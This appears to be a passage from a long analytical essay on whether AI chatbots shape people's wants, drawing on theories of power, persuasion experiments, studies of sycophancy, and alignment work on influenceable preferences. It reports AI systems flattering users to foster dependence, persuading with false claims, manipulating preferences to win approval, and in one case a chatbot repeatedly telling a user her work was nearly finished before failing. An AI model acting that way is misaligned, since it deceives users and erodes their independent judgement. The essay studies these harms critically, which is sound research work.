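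Flattery can strengthen people's desire to keep using an AI system, which directly benefits the company behind it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received flattering answers about a conflict judged themselves 1.08 points more in the right on the study's rating scale, were 0.53 points less willing to repair the relationship, and were 0.51 points more inclined to return to the model. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers more highly.

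That last result matters for Oberman's model of growing reliance, in which a flattering answer at first loses the advisor some approval, so flattery benefits the advisor only in a long relationship. If people immediately prefer the flattering answer, training a system on their approval rewards flattery even in a short session.

People may use an assistant every day, so researchers also need trials with repeated conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026) randomly assigned each person to one of four models and had them discuss one topic, such as climate change, over four weeks. The resulting dataset contains more than 30,000 conversational turns. Researchers can use it to test whether the models' effects differ and to track how people respond from week to week. To measure how four weeks of conversation affect what people want, they would also need a comparable group that did not talk to a model about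 the topic.

### How the trials meet the four conditions

The table places each trial against the four conditions. A dash marks a point that the findings described above do not settle.

| Trial | Did wants change? | Did the change last? | Did people miss or disown it? | Whom did it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: political issues | Policy opinions changed | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month | – | Researchers chose the side |
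| Lin and colleagues, 2025: elections | Support for candidates changed | About a third remained after a month | No: they knew the AI would try to persuade them | Researchers chose the candidate |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI against experts | Policy opinions and donations changed | Opinions: about a seventh remained after 5–10 months; donations: no detectable effect after 4.5 months | Researchers did not tell people whether they faced an AI | Researchers chose the side; a real charity received donations |
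| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, 2025: campaign videos | Policy opinions, no more than after a video | – | – | Researchers chose the side |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: petitions | Mostly no: supporters acted on existing wants | – | – | Real campaign groups |
| *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence*, 2025: defence budget | Spending preferences changed | – | Some people moved the other way | Researchers chose the values |
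| Jakesch and colleagues, 2023: writing | Opinions changed | – | – | Researchers chose the slant |
| Writing study in beSpacific, 2026 | Opinions changed | – | Most people missed it | Researchers chose the slant |
| Salvi and colleagues, 2026: shopping | Choice of book changed | – | Most missed it; a few disowned it | Imaginary sponsors |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2026: values | Yes, for a short time | No: it had faded by the next task | – | Nobody in particular |
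| Teng and colleagues, 2026: moral judgement | Moral judgements changed | Yes, for two weeks | Probably missed, but weak evidence | Researchers chose the direction |
| *General Intellectual Humility*, 2026 | A disposition changed | Yes, for two weeks | – | – |
| *Sycophantic AI*, 2025: flattery | Wish to return and willingness to make peace changed | – | – | The provider, if people return |

None of these trials meets all four conditions. The shopping trial comes closest, because a real sponsor would profit from the same method and most people did not notice it. Researchers would also have to show that people still wanted the promoted kind of book weeks later.

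The evidence that chatbots can change stated opinions within a session is very strong. The evidence that some of this change lasts a month is also good, because two large studies found it, although they shared some researchers. Evidence of lasting change in what people want is much weaker. It comes mainly from the two trials that followed people for a fortnight, one of which was small and the other of which made people more open-minded. Neither trial involved an organisation that stood to gain.

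### How a trial's design can inflate or hide an effect

The effect a trial measures depends on its control group. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The message must therefore have moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A researcher could correctly report an effect of about 10 points by comparing the conversation with no persuasion, or about 3 points by comparing it with the message.

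For a study of power, the best control is whatever people would have encountered without the AI system. If a party replaces its canvassers with chatbots, the relevant effect is the difference between the chatbots' effect and the canvassers', because the canvassers would also have changed some minds. Rahman and colleagues gave their control group AI-written text to read, so their result measures the added effect of conversation and would not include any change in values caused by reading the text.

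Researchers can also double an apparent effect by comparing two systems slanted in opposite directions. If one chatbot moves people an average of 3 points to the left and another moves them an average of 3 points to the right, the gap is 6 points, although each chatbot's effect is only 3.

Awareness of persuasion is hard to measure because asking about bias may make people think of it. Teng and colleagues asked only how much participants liked each chatbot and how convincing it was, then inferred from the similar ratings that nobody had noticed the persuasion. But people can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is trying to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues did better by asking whether people had noticed any bias and then which books the system had favoured. Even so, someone may notice that a chatbot favours a book and still believe that its advice had no effect on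 them. A thorough check would measure the outcome first, then ask separately about the system's aim and about changes in the person's own view.

Participants who know a study's aim may change their answers to please the researchers. Those in the election trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which could have had this effect or put them on their guard. In the contest between AI and experts, the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human. They also did not ask people whether they thought it was, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected later ones. This makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show how people would respond to a chatbot if they knew it was one.

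Warnings may work if people get them while they are being manipulated. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people rarely detected manipulation by a chatbot but complied less when warned as it happened. General warnings about bias, such as those in the writing study, may be too vague to help people decide which sentences to distrust.

Measuring opinions again months later removes much of the inflation. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people who had talked with AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders, who included ordinary members of the public as well as experts, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The remaining AI effect is hard to explain as politeness towards the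 researchers, but the first measurement alone would have overstated the lasting change almost sevenfold.

Measuring only after a delay can also miss influence that recurs. Rahman and colleagues found a shift in values that was present while people were giving their advice but gone by the next task. If someone consults a chatbot before every important decision, a brief shift each time could affect those decisions as much as a permanent change in values would. Researchers should measure what people want while they are using the system and again some time after they stop.

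Nearly all of the political trials paid people to take part, which guarantees attention that a campaign would have to win. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only one person in 50 would finish it without payment, the average effect on everyone the campaign approached would be 0.2 points. This calculation may underestimate the effect of chatbots that people already use by choice. In the 2025 experiments, participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they continued for seven on average. Paid surveys can also miss an effect, because participants have had no time to develop the trust that someone may place in an assistant after a year of good advice.

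### Whether open argument is power

Under Dahl's formula, a chatbot that changes a voter's mind with true and relevant facts has power over that voter. Lukes was undecided about such cases. If every good argument counted as the third face of power, teachers and honest newspapers would be its leading examples. It is better to reserve the term for influence that depends on something the person would object to if they knew about it, such as a hidden sponsor, false claims or the removal of opposing arguments.

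By that test, much AI persuasion is less innocent than it looks. In the 2025 experiments, models persuaded people best when they supplied many factual claims, but the methods that increased the number of claims often made the claims less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the later contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

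But the falsehoods may not be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. Some of the models in the 2026 contest were also more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A mostly accurate chatbot that replaced a misleading leaflet could leave voters better informed, even if it changed more minds.

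Even honest argument can give power to whoever decides which arguments people hear. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could influence public contests by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A researcher could test this by letting some participants question a model that argues one side, and others question two models that argue opposite sides. If opinions shift in the first group but hardly in the second, the one-sided choice of arguments explains most of the effect. This influence would be closer to the second face of power, because the supplier has kept an option from being properly considered.

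### A trial for the housing office

The county could use these methods to test whether its assistant leads tenants to accept long waits for repairs. Suppose it randomly gives 1,000 tenants the current assistant and another 1,000 a version that gives the same facts but never describes a delay as normal. Three months later, independent interviewers ask the tenants how long a wait they would accept if they could get a quicker repair at no risk or extra cost. In the first group, 30 per cent say they would accept a year, compared with 22 per cent in the second.

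The interviewers then tell everyone how long repairs take in neighbouring counties and ask again. The figures become 24 and 21 per cent. Correcting beliefs has reduced the gap from 8 points to 3. The remaining 3 points might reflect a change in what tenants want, but the margin of error for groups of this size is nearly 4 points either way, so they could also be due to chance. The county would need about 3,300 tenants in each group to reduce the margin to 2 points.

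If a gap remained in the larger trial, the interviewers could show tenants the assistant's instructions and ask whether they still thought a year's wait was acceptable. The investigator would also need to find out who wrote the remarks about normal delays, who could remove them, and whether the county saved money when tenants stopped asking for repairs.

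## How to look for quiescence among people who use AI

The housing office's trial would need thousands of tenants and two versions of the assistant. An investigator who arrives after a system has been running for two years will usually find one version and few complaints. Gaventa faced a similar problem in the Clear Fork Valley, where he had to work out whether people's silence meant agreement, fear or a change in what they wanted.

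The table lists observable signs of quiescence among people who use an AI system or are subject to its decisions. Every sign also has an innocent explanation, so the last column gives an observation that would help to distinguish that explanation from quiescence.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Few people appeal against automated decisions | The decisions are right, or people are busy | Whether decisions that nobody appealed were correct, and whether appeals rise when appealing is easier |
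| Complaints fall but outcomes do not improve | Staff reply faster, or help in ways the figures miss | What people who still have the problem say, whether or not they complained |
| People ask the system before forming their own view | They are saving time on matters it handles well | Whether they still look things up in difficult cases |
| People keep using a system after a serious error | It is still useful overall | Whether they begin to check it or try a rival |
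| Workers follow a system's instructions without objecting | The instructions are sensible | What workers do and say when managers cannot see |
| Complaints rise when the system is withdrawn or changed | People miss a good service | When the problems behind the complaints began |

### Missing appeals and falling complaints

Suppose the housing office refuses 1,000 claims in a year on its assistant's recommendation. Forty claimants appeal and 20 win, so a manager who counts only successful appeals might conclude that 2 per cent of the refusals were wrong. The investigator takes a random 200 of the 960 refusals that nobody appealed and asks experienced caseworkers to decide them again without seeing the recommendation. They would have accepted 30, or 15 per cent. That implies about 144 wrong refusals among the 960, or between roughly 100 and 190 after allowing for sampling error. The claimants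 in those cases must have kept quiet for some reason other than the refusal being correct.

The investigator then has to find out what does explain the silence. The office could send half of newly refused claimants the usual letter, and the other half a letter naming an adviser who will file an appeal for them for free. About 12 per cent of wrongly refused claimants now appeal and win (20 of 164). If the adviser raised that to 60 per cent, most of the silence would have come from lack of time, the effort of appealing, or ignorance of the right to appeal. But if the office knew that a 14-page form was putting people off and kept it, keeping the form could be a nondecision.

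Interviews with people who still do not appeal can show whether fear or belief is stopping them. One claimant may fear that the office will hold an appeal against her next time. Another may think the refusal must be right because a computer calculated it. She has a false belief about her own case, which is closer to Lukes's third dimension of power. Showing her the caseworkers' decision would test whether only her belief had changed or whether what she wants had changed too.

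A fall in complaints needs a similar check against the facts. Suppose inspectors find damp in 1,200 of the county's flats both before and after the assistant arrives, but the number of those flats whose tenants complain in a quarter falls from 300 to 180, or from 25 to 15 per cent. The tenants may be satisfied because the assistant quickly arranges dehumidifiers, or they may have taken their complaints to councillors instead. The investigator should count those complaints, as well as conversations in which a tenant mentioned damp to the assistant but never reached the complaint form. The interviews should start from the list of damp flats, because tenants who have stopped complaining will not appear in the complaint records.

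### People who stop forming their own view

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) proposes a test for when asking for advice has become handing over judgement. It predicts that, in some areas of life, people who repeatedly receive confident AI advice will follow it more often and search less for information themselves. Evidence that they deliberate as much as before, or more, would count against the prediction.

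The housing office could test this with its computer logs. Suppose that on 80 per cent of claims in January, officers open the claimant's payslips before looking at the recommendation, but in July they do so on only 30 per cent. They may have stopped thinking about claims, or they may have learned which claims are routine. If they still open the payslips first on nearly all the complicated claims, the second explanation is better.

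The amount of work people hand over to AI is, by itself, a poor sign of quiescence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and the model made most decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got the model to do more work per instruction, so heavy delegation can reflect expertise.

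A Stanford laboratory found a similar pattern in about 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from April and May 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that over half involved consequential tasks, those that affect other people or are hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters of conversations the person set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote. This is evidence against the idea that most users have given up their own judgement, but it cannot show where their directions came from. For example, a man who tells Claude to write a letter ending his relationship is directing the work, even if he reached the decision after weeks of asking Claude about his partner.

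### The study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked directly for conversations in which Claude might weaken a user's own judgement. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and distinguished three kinds of distortion. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

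- Reality distortion: the AI leads her to believe that the forest is only scrubland.
- Value judgement distortion: under the AI's influence, she ranks economic needs above nature, although that is not what she really values.
- Action distortion: she asks the AI to write a public comment for her and submits it, although it does not express her position.

Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the study mainly measured each conversation's potential to lead to distortion. A small Claude model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in these conversations from "none" to "severe". Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user's regret or an action based on a false belief.

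The table gives the results. The rates of severe potential for value judgements and actions come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
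| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

In this sample, 0.048 per cent is about 720 conversations and 0.018 per cent is about 270. The risk depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1 per cent of those on software. Anthropic's summary gives about 9.5 per cent for relationships.

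Value judgement distortion is the closest of the three to the third face, because it concerns what people care about. The study detected no actual cases, but this is only weak evidence that there were none. It could detect a case only if the user showed in the same conversation that they recognised the harm, and someone whose values had really changed might see nothing to regret. The researchers also found no clear example to test this part of their method on.

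They then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For each kind of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received more approval than average. This might be quiescence, since people seem pleased with something that could harm them, or the users may have received good advice that the classifier was wrong to flag.

Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and well below it where there were signs of distorted actions or values. The low approval is partly a product of the definition, because regret counted as one of those signs, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to approve of it. Asking all the users again a month later would be a better test of whether their approval lasts.

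### How far to trust the classifier

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations for the three kinds of distortion and four related qualities, such as how dependent the user seemed. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74 per cent of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96 per cent. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

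Fifty conversations are also too few to check a very rare result. The 0.076 per cent with severe potential for reality distortion comes to about 1,140 conversations, which is 1 per cent of those that passed the first screen. If the model wrongly called one in every 100 harmless conversations severe, it could have produced nearly the whole figure by mistake. The screening could have caused an error in the opposite direction, because in a separate test it discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. The percentages are therefore a rough indication that severe cases are rare, not precise measurements.

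Sharma and colleagues suggest that their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but false positives could make the same figures too high. The researchers also treated each transcript separately, so they could not tell whether a user checked the advice elsewhere or came back the next day with doubts. Anthropic's models rated the transcripts, and two of the four authors, including the lead author, worked there. The team published its rating instructions, so outsiders could try them on conversations with other companies' systems.

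The study's descriptions of users' behavior call for more caution than its percentages. The descriptions come from software that groups similar conversations and has Claude describe each group. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that such descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and cannot support strong claims about how common a harm is. Sharma and colleagues used them to estimate how often users pushed back against Claude's advice. Their finding that users rarely did is therefore less secure than the ratings.

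They also found that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, and the researchers could not tell which.

### Daily users who feel more capable

An ethnographic study, *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), gives a much more favourable picture. The researchers studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded video diaries, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. A friend or relative joined 12 of the participants for another interview, which helped to reveal differences between what people said about their habits and what others saw.

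The most common experience was feeling more able to shape one's own life. A woman in Singapore said that AI had improved how she spoke and wrote at work, and that her male colleagues now respected her more. A parent there had learned enough about autism to question their son's clinicians. If these accounts are accurate, AI gave both of them more power in dealing with other people.

Serious errors did not put people off. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she believed that AI had also helped her recognise spiritual abuse and escape from a religious cult. Without that reason, her loyalty might look like that of the valley's miners to a union leadership that had harmed them.

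The study also found something close to resignation. Few participants thought that AI had given them more influence over institutions, and many worried about its effects on society. Elsa, an actor and writer in Germany, said of those effects, "I can't stop it." She had not come to want what she feared, so her remark is not evidence that her wants had been shaped. She may also be right that one person cannot do much. An investigator could ask what she would do if she were invited to help a campaign with a real chance of success.

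People with unstable lives used chatbots most widely and reported the largest gains. Angela, who had several jobs and had recently lost a parent, used one as an adviser, a nutritionist and a "big sister". She said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT", and credited the chatbot with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the conversations showing heavy reliance involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed. Someone in that position may both benefit from the chatbot and depend on it.

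The two studies are compatible, because Sharma and colleagues found rare conversations that looked harmful, while Beacock and colleagues recorded how people felt about months of use. People can feel more capable without being so, and Beacock and colleagues accept that some gains may be illusory. Their sample contained only active users, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on chatbots in disgust. Google funded their study, and the researchers worked for Google or its research partner, Gemic. A researcher could test the participants' accounts by comparing their pay or health over several years with that of similar people who did not use AI.

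### Workers who only appear to comply

Scott's work on peasants suggests that an investigator should look for hidden resistance before concluding that workers accept a system. Suppose an app tells 200 delivery drivers which route to take and how long each stop should last. The company receives two complaints in a year. But satellite records show that the drivers leave the recommended route on 30 per cent of trips, and that many report finished deliveries late to make their pace look steady.

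The drivers may just know better routes than the ones the app gives them. The investigator can test this by separating detours that save time from those that create a break the app does not allow. Interviews away from work, with a promise that the company will not see the answers, would show what the drivers think of the targets. If they call the targets impossible and explain how they get round them, the app controls some of what they do, but they do not believe the targets are fair.

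The investigator should also compare drivers on permanent contracts with drivers the company can drop at any time. If both groups have the same targets but only the permanent drivers object openly, the others are most likely silent because they fear losing work.

Publishing the results could harm the people in the study. A manager who learned how drivers were disguising their breaks might ask the app's supplier to prevent it, which would remove the drivers' protection and the evidence that they objected.

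### When the system is withdrawn or changed

With AI, the "abnormal times" that Lukes recommended studying include breakdowns, new versions, price rises and the end of a contract. Suppose the housing office's contract for its assistant ends and complaints double the following month. The investigator should find out when the problem behind each complaint began. If most complaints are about unanswered telephones, tenants miss the assistant, but if most are about year-old damp, the assistant may have been holding complaints back. Tenants' earlier messages to it might show whether they already minded the damp or had come to think it normal. Withdrawing the assistant in different districts in different months would help rule out other causes, such as a wet winter.

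Distress at losing a system is weak evidence of domination, because people would also be upset to lose a good doctor. Sharma and colleagues describe users who worried about message limits or losing a conversation. Their later behavior is more informative. They might turn to friends, start looking things up themselves, move to another chatbot, or find that they cannot manage an ordinary decision.

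An investigator can also leave the system in place and change what people know about it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants talked with an AI companion called Day for a month, and interviewers then revealed in stages how it worked. The housing office could reveal its assistant's instructions in stages too, and ask tenants after each stage whether they were still satisfied. If tenants were no longer satisfied once they learned that the assistant was meant to discourage inspections, their satisfaction had depended on not knowing this. If they remained satisfied, the investigator would still have to check whether they had a realistic alternative, since people may make the best of something they cannot avoid.

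### Where the comparison with the valley fails

No AI company controls its users' jobs, houses and shops as the coal company did in the Clear Fork Valley, and users can often leave. Teddy, an American salesman in the study by Beacock and colleagues, switched to DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck on a task. When a user like him stays with a product and does not complain, satisfaction is a much better explanation than it was for the coal company's tenants.

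Easy exit can also hide discontent. If everyone who dislikes a chatbot stops using it, a survey of the remaining users will find almost universal approval. The investigator should therefore interview people who have left and ask whether they first tried to get something changed.

Many people subject to AI systems have no such choice. The housing office's tenants cannot apply to a different one, and the delivery drivers cannot switch apps without changing jobs. Here the comparison with the valley is closer, because the organisation that runs the system also controls something people need. Before interpreting anyone's silence, an investigator should find out whether that person could refuse the system and what they would lose by refusing.

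Gaventa traced the valley's quiescence to open conflicts that residents had lost, whereas most chatbot users have never fought the company that provides the service. Anthropic's summary says that users are "not being passively manipulated" and that they hand over their judgement voluntarily. That conclusion is convenient for a developer, and the experiments on flattery suggest that a system's answers can encourage people to return.

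Sharma and colleagues tested whether training might favour such answers. They took a model of the kind that scores answers during Claude's training and had it choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented conversations. This changed the share of answers that supported distortion only slightly, so the scoring model did not strongly favour those answers, but it did little to prevent them.

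It is also harder to say who gains. The coal company benefited directly when its tenants kept quiet. Bahrami (2025) argues that people dominated through AI are often unaware of it, but that this dominance is unstable and does not automatically serve a ruling elite. The argument is conceptual, so an investigator has to find out who benefits in each case. A landlord whose assistant discourages repair requests saves money on every tenant who gives up. An AI company gains nothing obvious when a user wrongly concludes that his neighbours are spying on him, unless the belief keeps him paying for more conversations.

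## Whether real interests can serve as a test of AI influence

If a chatbot has convinced a man that his neighbours are spying on him, an investigator doesn't need a theory of real interests to conclude that he is worse off, because the belief is false. It is harder to judge whether a housing office's assistant has harmed a tenant who has stopped asking for repairs, since she may be satisfied for good reasons. To claim that it has, an investigator needs some standard other than what she now says she wants.

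### Four tests

In the regret test, an investigator asks people later, once they know more, whether they stand by their choice. The test corresponds to the first sense of real interests, informed and autonomous preference. The investigator records the choice, supplies the missing facts from a source the AI system does not control, and asks again. Asking twice is better because people's answers change over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that a changed moral judgement may reflect a better-formed view, or only a shortcut that people adopt after many similar questions.

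Regret also depends on luck. Sharma and colleagues describe users who sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". A user whose message won his partner back might never have written that, even though the words weren't his either. So the investigator should also question people for whom things went well.

The comparison test estimates the counterfactual baseline by comparing users with similar people who did not use the system. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind with 2,302 British adults. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the advice group said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

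This trial cannot show how people would have fared without AI, because the control group also talked to a chatbot, and 59.5 per cent of its members said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The trial measures the effect of personal advice compared with a chat about hobbies.

The needs test uses the second sense of real interests. The investigator checks whether people have what they need, such as health and shelter. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) explains why such a test matters for AI. If a system can create a want and then satisfy it, the person's satisfaction is poor evidence that their life is going well. But a list of needs doesn't help much in judging whether a chatbot harmed a voter by changing her mind about tariffs.

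The process test concerns how the want was formed, which is the third sense of real interests. The evidence includes the system's instructions, its logs and who sponsors it. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which moves an audience towards a chosen view, with philosophical questioning in the Socratic tradition, which on its account leaves people's views their own. An assistant is using rhetoric when it tells a tenant that "most people find the wait acceptable". Asking what she would do if repairs were quick leaves her more room to decide, although whoever chooses the questions still has some influence over her answer.

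People respond to the quality of reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. This is encouraging, but people can judge only the reasons they see.

### The tenants who did not claim

Suppose the county gives its assistant to tenants in some districts and not in similar ones nearby. Over a year, 12 per cent of tenants with the assistant file a repair claim, and 81 per cent say they are satisfied with the office. Among tenants without it, 20 per cent file and 70 per cent say they are satisfied. An adviser from outside the office then explains their legal entitlements to 100 tenants who have the assistant and did not file. Thirty say they wish they had filed.

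| Test | Result so far | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | The assistant fails for 30 of 100 non-filers, while the other 70 stand by their choice | The answers of non-filers who never had the assistant |
| Comparison | The assistant cut claims by 8 points and raised satisfaction by 11, so it had an influence, good or bad | Differences between the districts before the assistant arrived |
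| Needs | No verdict, because nobody has inspected the flats | Repairs that the office did without a claim |
| Process | Suspicious, because outside information changed people's minds | What the assistant told tenants about their entitlements |

The evidence is not enough to show that the assistant was a success, as a manager who looked only at satisfaction would conclude, or a scandal, as a tenants' group could claim from the regret figure.

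Of the tenants with the assistant, 88 per cent did not file, so the 30 in 100 non-filers who regretted it make up about 26 per cent of the whole group. The assistant reduced filing by only 8 percentage points, so it probably did not cause most of that regret. Without it, many of these tenants might still have been unaware of their entitlements.

To find out, the adviser should ask non-filers in the other districts the same question. With the assistant, 12 per cent filed and about another 26 per cent wish they had, so roughly 38 per cent would have filed if they had known the law. If the districts are alike and learning the law undoes everything the assistant did, the share elsewhere should also be 38 per cent. Since 20 per cent filed there, the remaining 18 points must come from the 80 per cent who did not, which means about 23 in every 100 non-filers should say they wish they had filed.

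If 35 in every 100 wished they had filed, the total elsewhere would be 48 per cent. Informed tenants with the assistant would then be about 10 points less inclined to claim than informed tenants without it, which might mean that the assistant had changed what they wanted as well as what they knew. A survey of 100 people in each group could not reliably detect this difference. The county would need to survey about 600 people in each group to reduce the margin of error for the difference between 23 and 30 in 100 to 5 points.

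The districts with the assistant have 80 fewer claims per 1,000 tenants. This may be only because the assistant books a plumber as soon as a tenant mentions a leak, so the tenant never needs to file a claim. If the office did 80 extra repairs per 1,000 tenants there without a claim, the tenants may be just as well housed, which would explain their satisfaction. But if it did no extra repairs, and inspectors find 80 more flats with unrepaired faults, the tenants have lost something they need, even if they are satisfied.

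The process test could give the opposite result from the needs test in either case. If the county told the assistant not to mention entitlements, the process was unfair even if every flat is dry, because the county had arranged for tenants to form their wants without knowing what they were entitled to. If the assistant explained the law clearly and tenants still did not claim, the process was fair, even if some flats are damp.

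### What AI makes harder

The county could make its comparison only because some districts had no assistant. Once every office uses one and tenants everywhere ask chatbots about damp, no comparison group remains. An investigator could record what people want before a system arrives, but the record will go out of date as rents and laws change. Comparing two versions of the assistant would still show what a particular instruction does, but not how tenants' wants differ from those of people who had never had one.

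AI also complicates the regret test, because people increasingly use it to reflect. If a tenant asks the assistant whether she was entitled to a repair, the system under investigation is also the source of the evidence about it. Asking a rival company's chatbot helps only partly, since it may draw on the same county web pages. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) says that legitimate changes in preference remain hard to distinguish from undue influence. The county should at least use a human adviser who has read the law.

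Training a system on its users' approval creates a further difficulty. Suppose the assistant describes a year's wait as normal. Tenants who believe this are less annoyed and give the answer a thumbs up, so the supplier trains the next version to say it more often. Approval rises again, and the supplier can sincerely report that tenants prefer the new version. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this kind of process "preference laundering" because the system's aims end up looking like the user's own. The paper presents this as a warning and gives no evidence that it has happened.

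Developers can also influence approval through how they collect it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers taught people to calculate how far each path in a delivery game fell short of the best possible score. The participants practised, received feedback on whether their preferences were "correct", and then supplied the preferences for training. This is a sensible way to get consistent data in a game with a known score. But if a housing supplier taught its raters that a good answer reassures the tenant, their approval would mostly reflect that training.

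### How alignment researchers have met the problem

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want, face the same difficulty when a system can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but is truly content. She would pass a simple version of the regret test, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

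Alignment methods usually represent what a person wants as one fixed reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. Carroll and colleagues give the person a different reward function for each state of mind, and let the AI's actions move the person from one state to another. In their main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it converts him, and he scores each later one at +100. The total after three rounds is +100, so an AI that maximises the sum of Bob's own scores will convert him if there are at least three rounds.

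They then compare eight answers to the question of whose scores should count:

| Whose judgement counts | Main objection |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| The person at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if it ends in approval |
| The person at the start | The AI holds people to wants they may have good reason to outgrow |
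| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help people improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, provided the AI leaves the course of their wants unchanged | Often the AI can do nothing useful |
| The person at the next moment only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI cannot plan ahead |
| One version of the person that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to do the picking |
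| Every version the person could become, each of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often only inaction qualifies |

The examples are deliberately simple and contain no data about real people, so they can show that each answer can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also observe that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome, such as one in which Bob dreads exercise until someone gets him to take it up. Calculations from the scores alone therefore cannot separate good influence from bad, and someone has to make a value judgement.

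One response is to rely on idealised preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The best-known proposal in AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" of 2004, which Carroll and colleagues class as an answer that picks one version of the person as correct. Nobody can observe these preferences, so someone has to infer them, and Benton's complaint that the observer decides applies in full. If an AI system infers them, the tenant may be unable to check whether its account of her idealised preferences is accurate.

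Pursuing even the right goal can lead to a bad result. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. If an AI persuades him to become one, he comes to hate the life. An assistant that continued to serve his original ambition would keep him writing even though it made him miserable.

Building on Carroll and colleagues, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept in *Constructive Alignment* that AI will change what people want, and they propose limits on how it does so. Under their proposal, the AI should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper values, leave them regretting the result, shift their wants too far from a baseline, or increase their factual errors. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open.

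Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence applies to the gap between users and the baseline, added up over time. Suppose the housing assistant leads tenants to accept waits two weeks longer than they otherwise would, and the gap then stays constant. The total grows by two every month and reaches 22 in the eleventh month, so it exceeds a limit of 20 even though the influence stopped growing long before. Kanwal and Tran leave open who sets the limit and what the baseline should be, though they suggest that in education it might be a human tutor. They also concede that comparing people with how they would have fared without the assistant is not enough when their lives would already include addiction or discrimination, since an assistant that helped someone stop drinking would also reach the limit. They judge regret from the standpoint the person ends up with, so that part of their proposal would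 not protect Alice.

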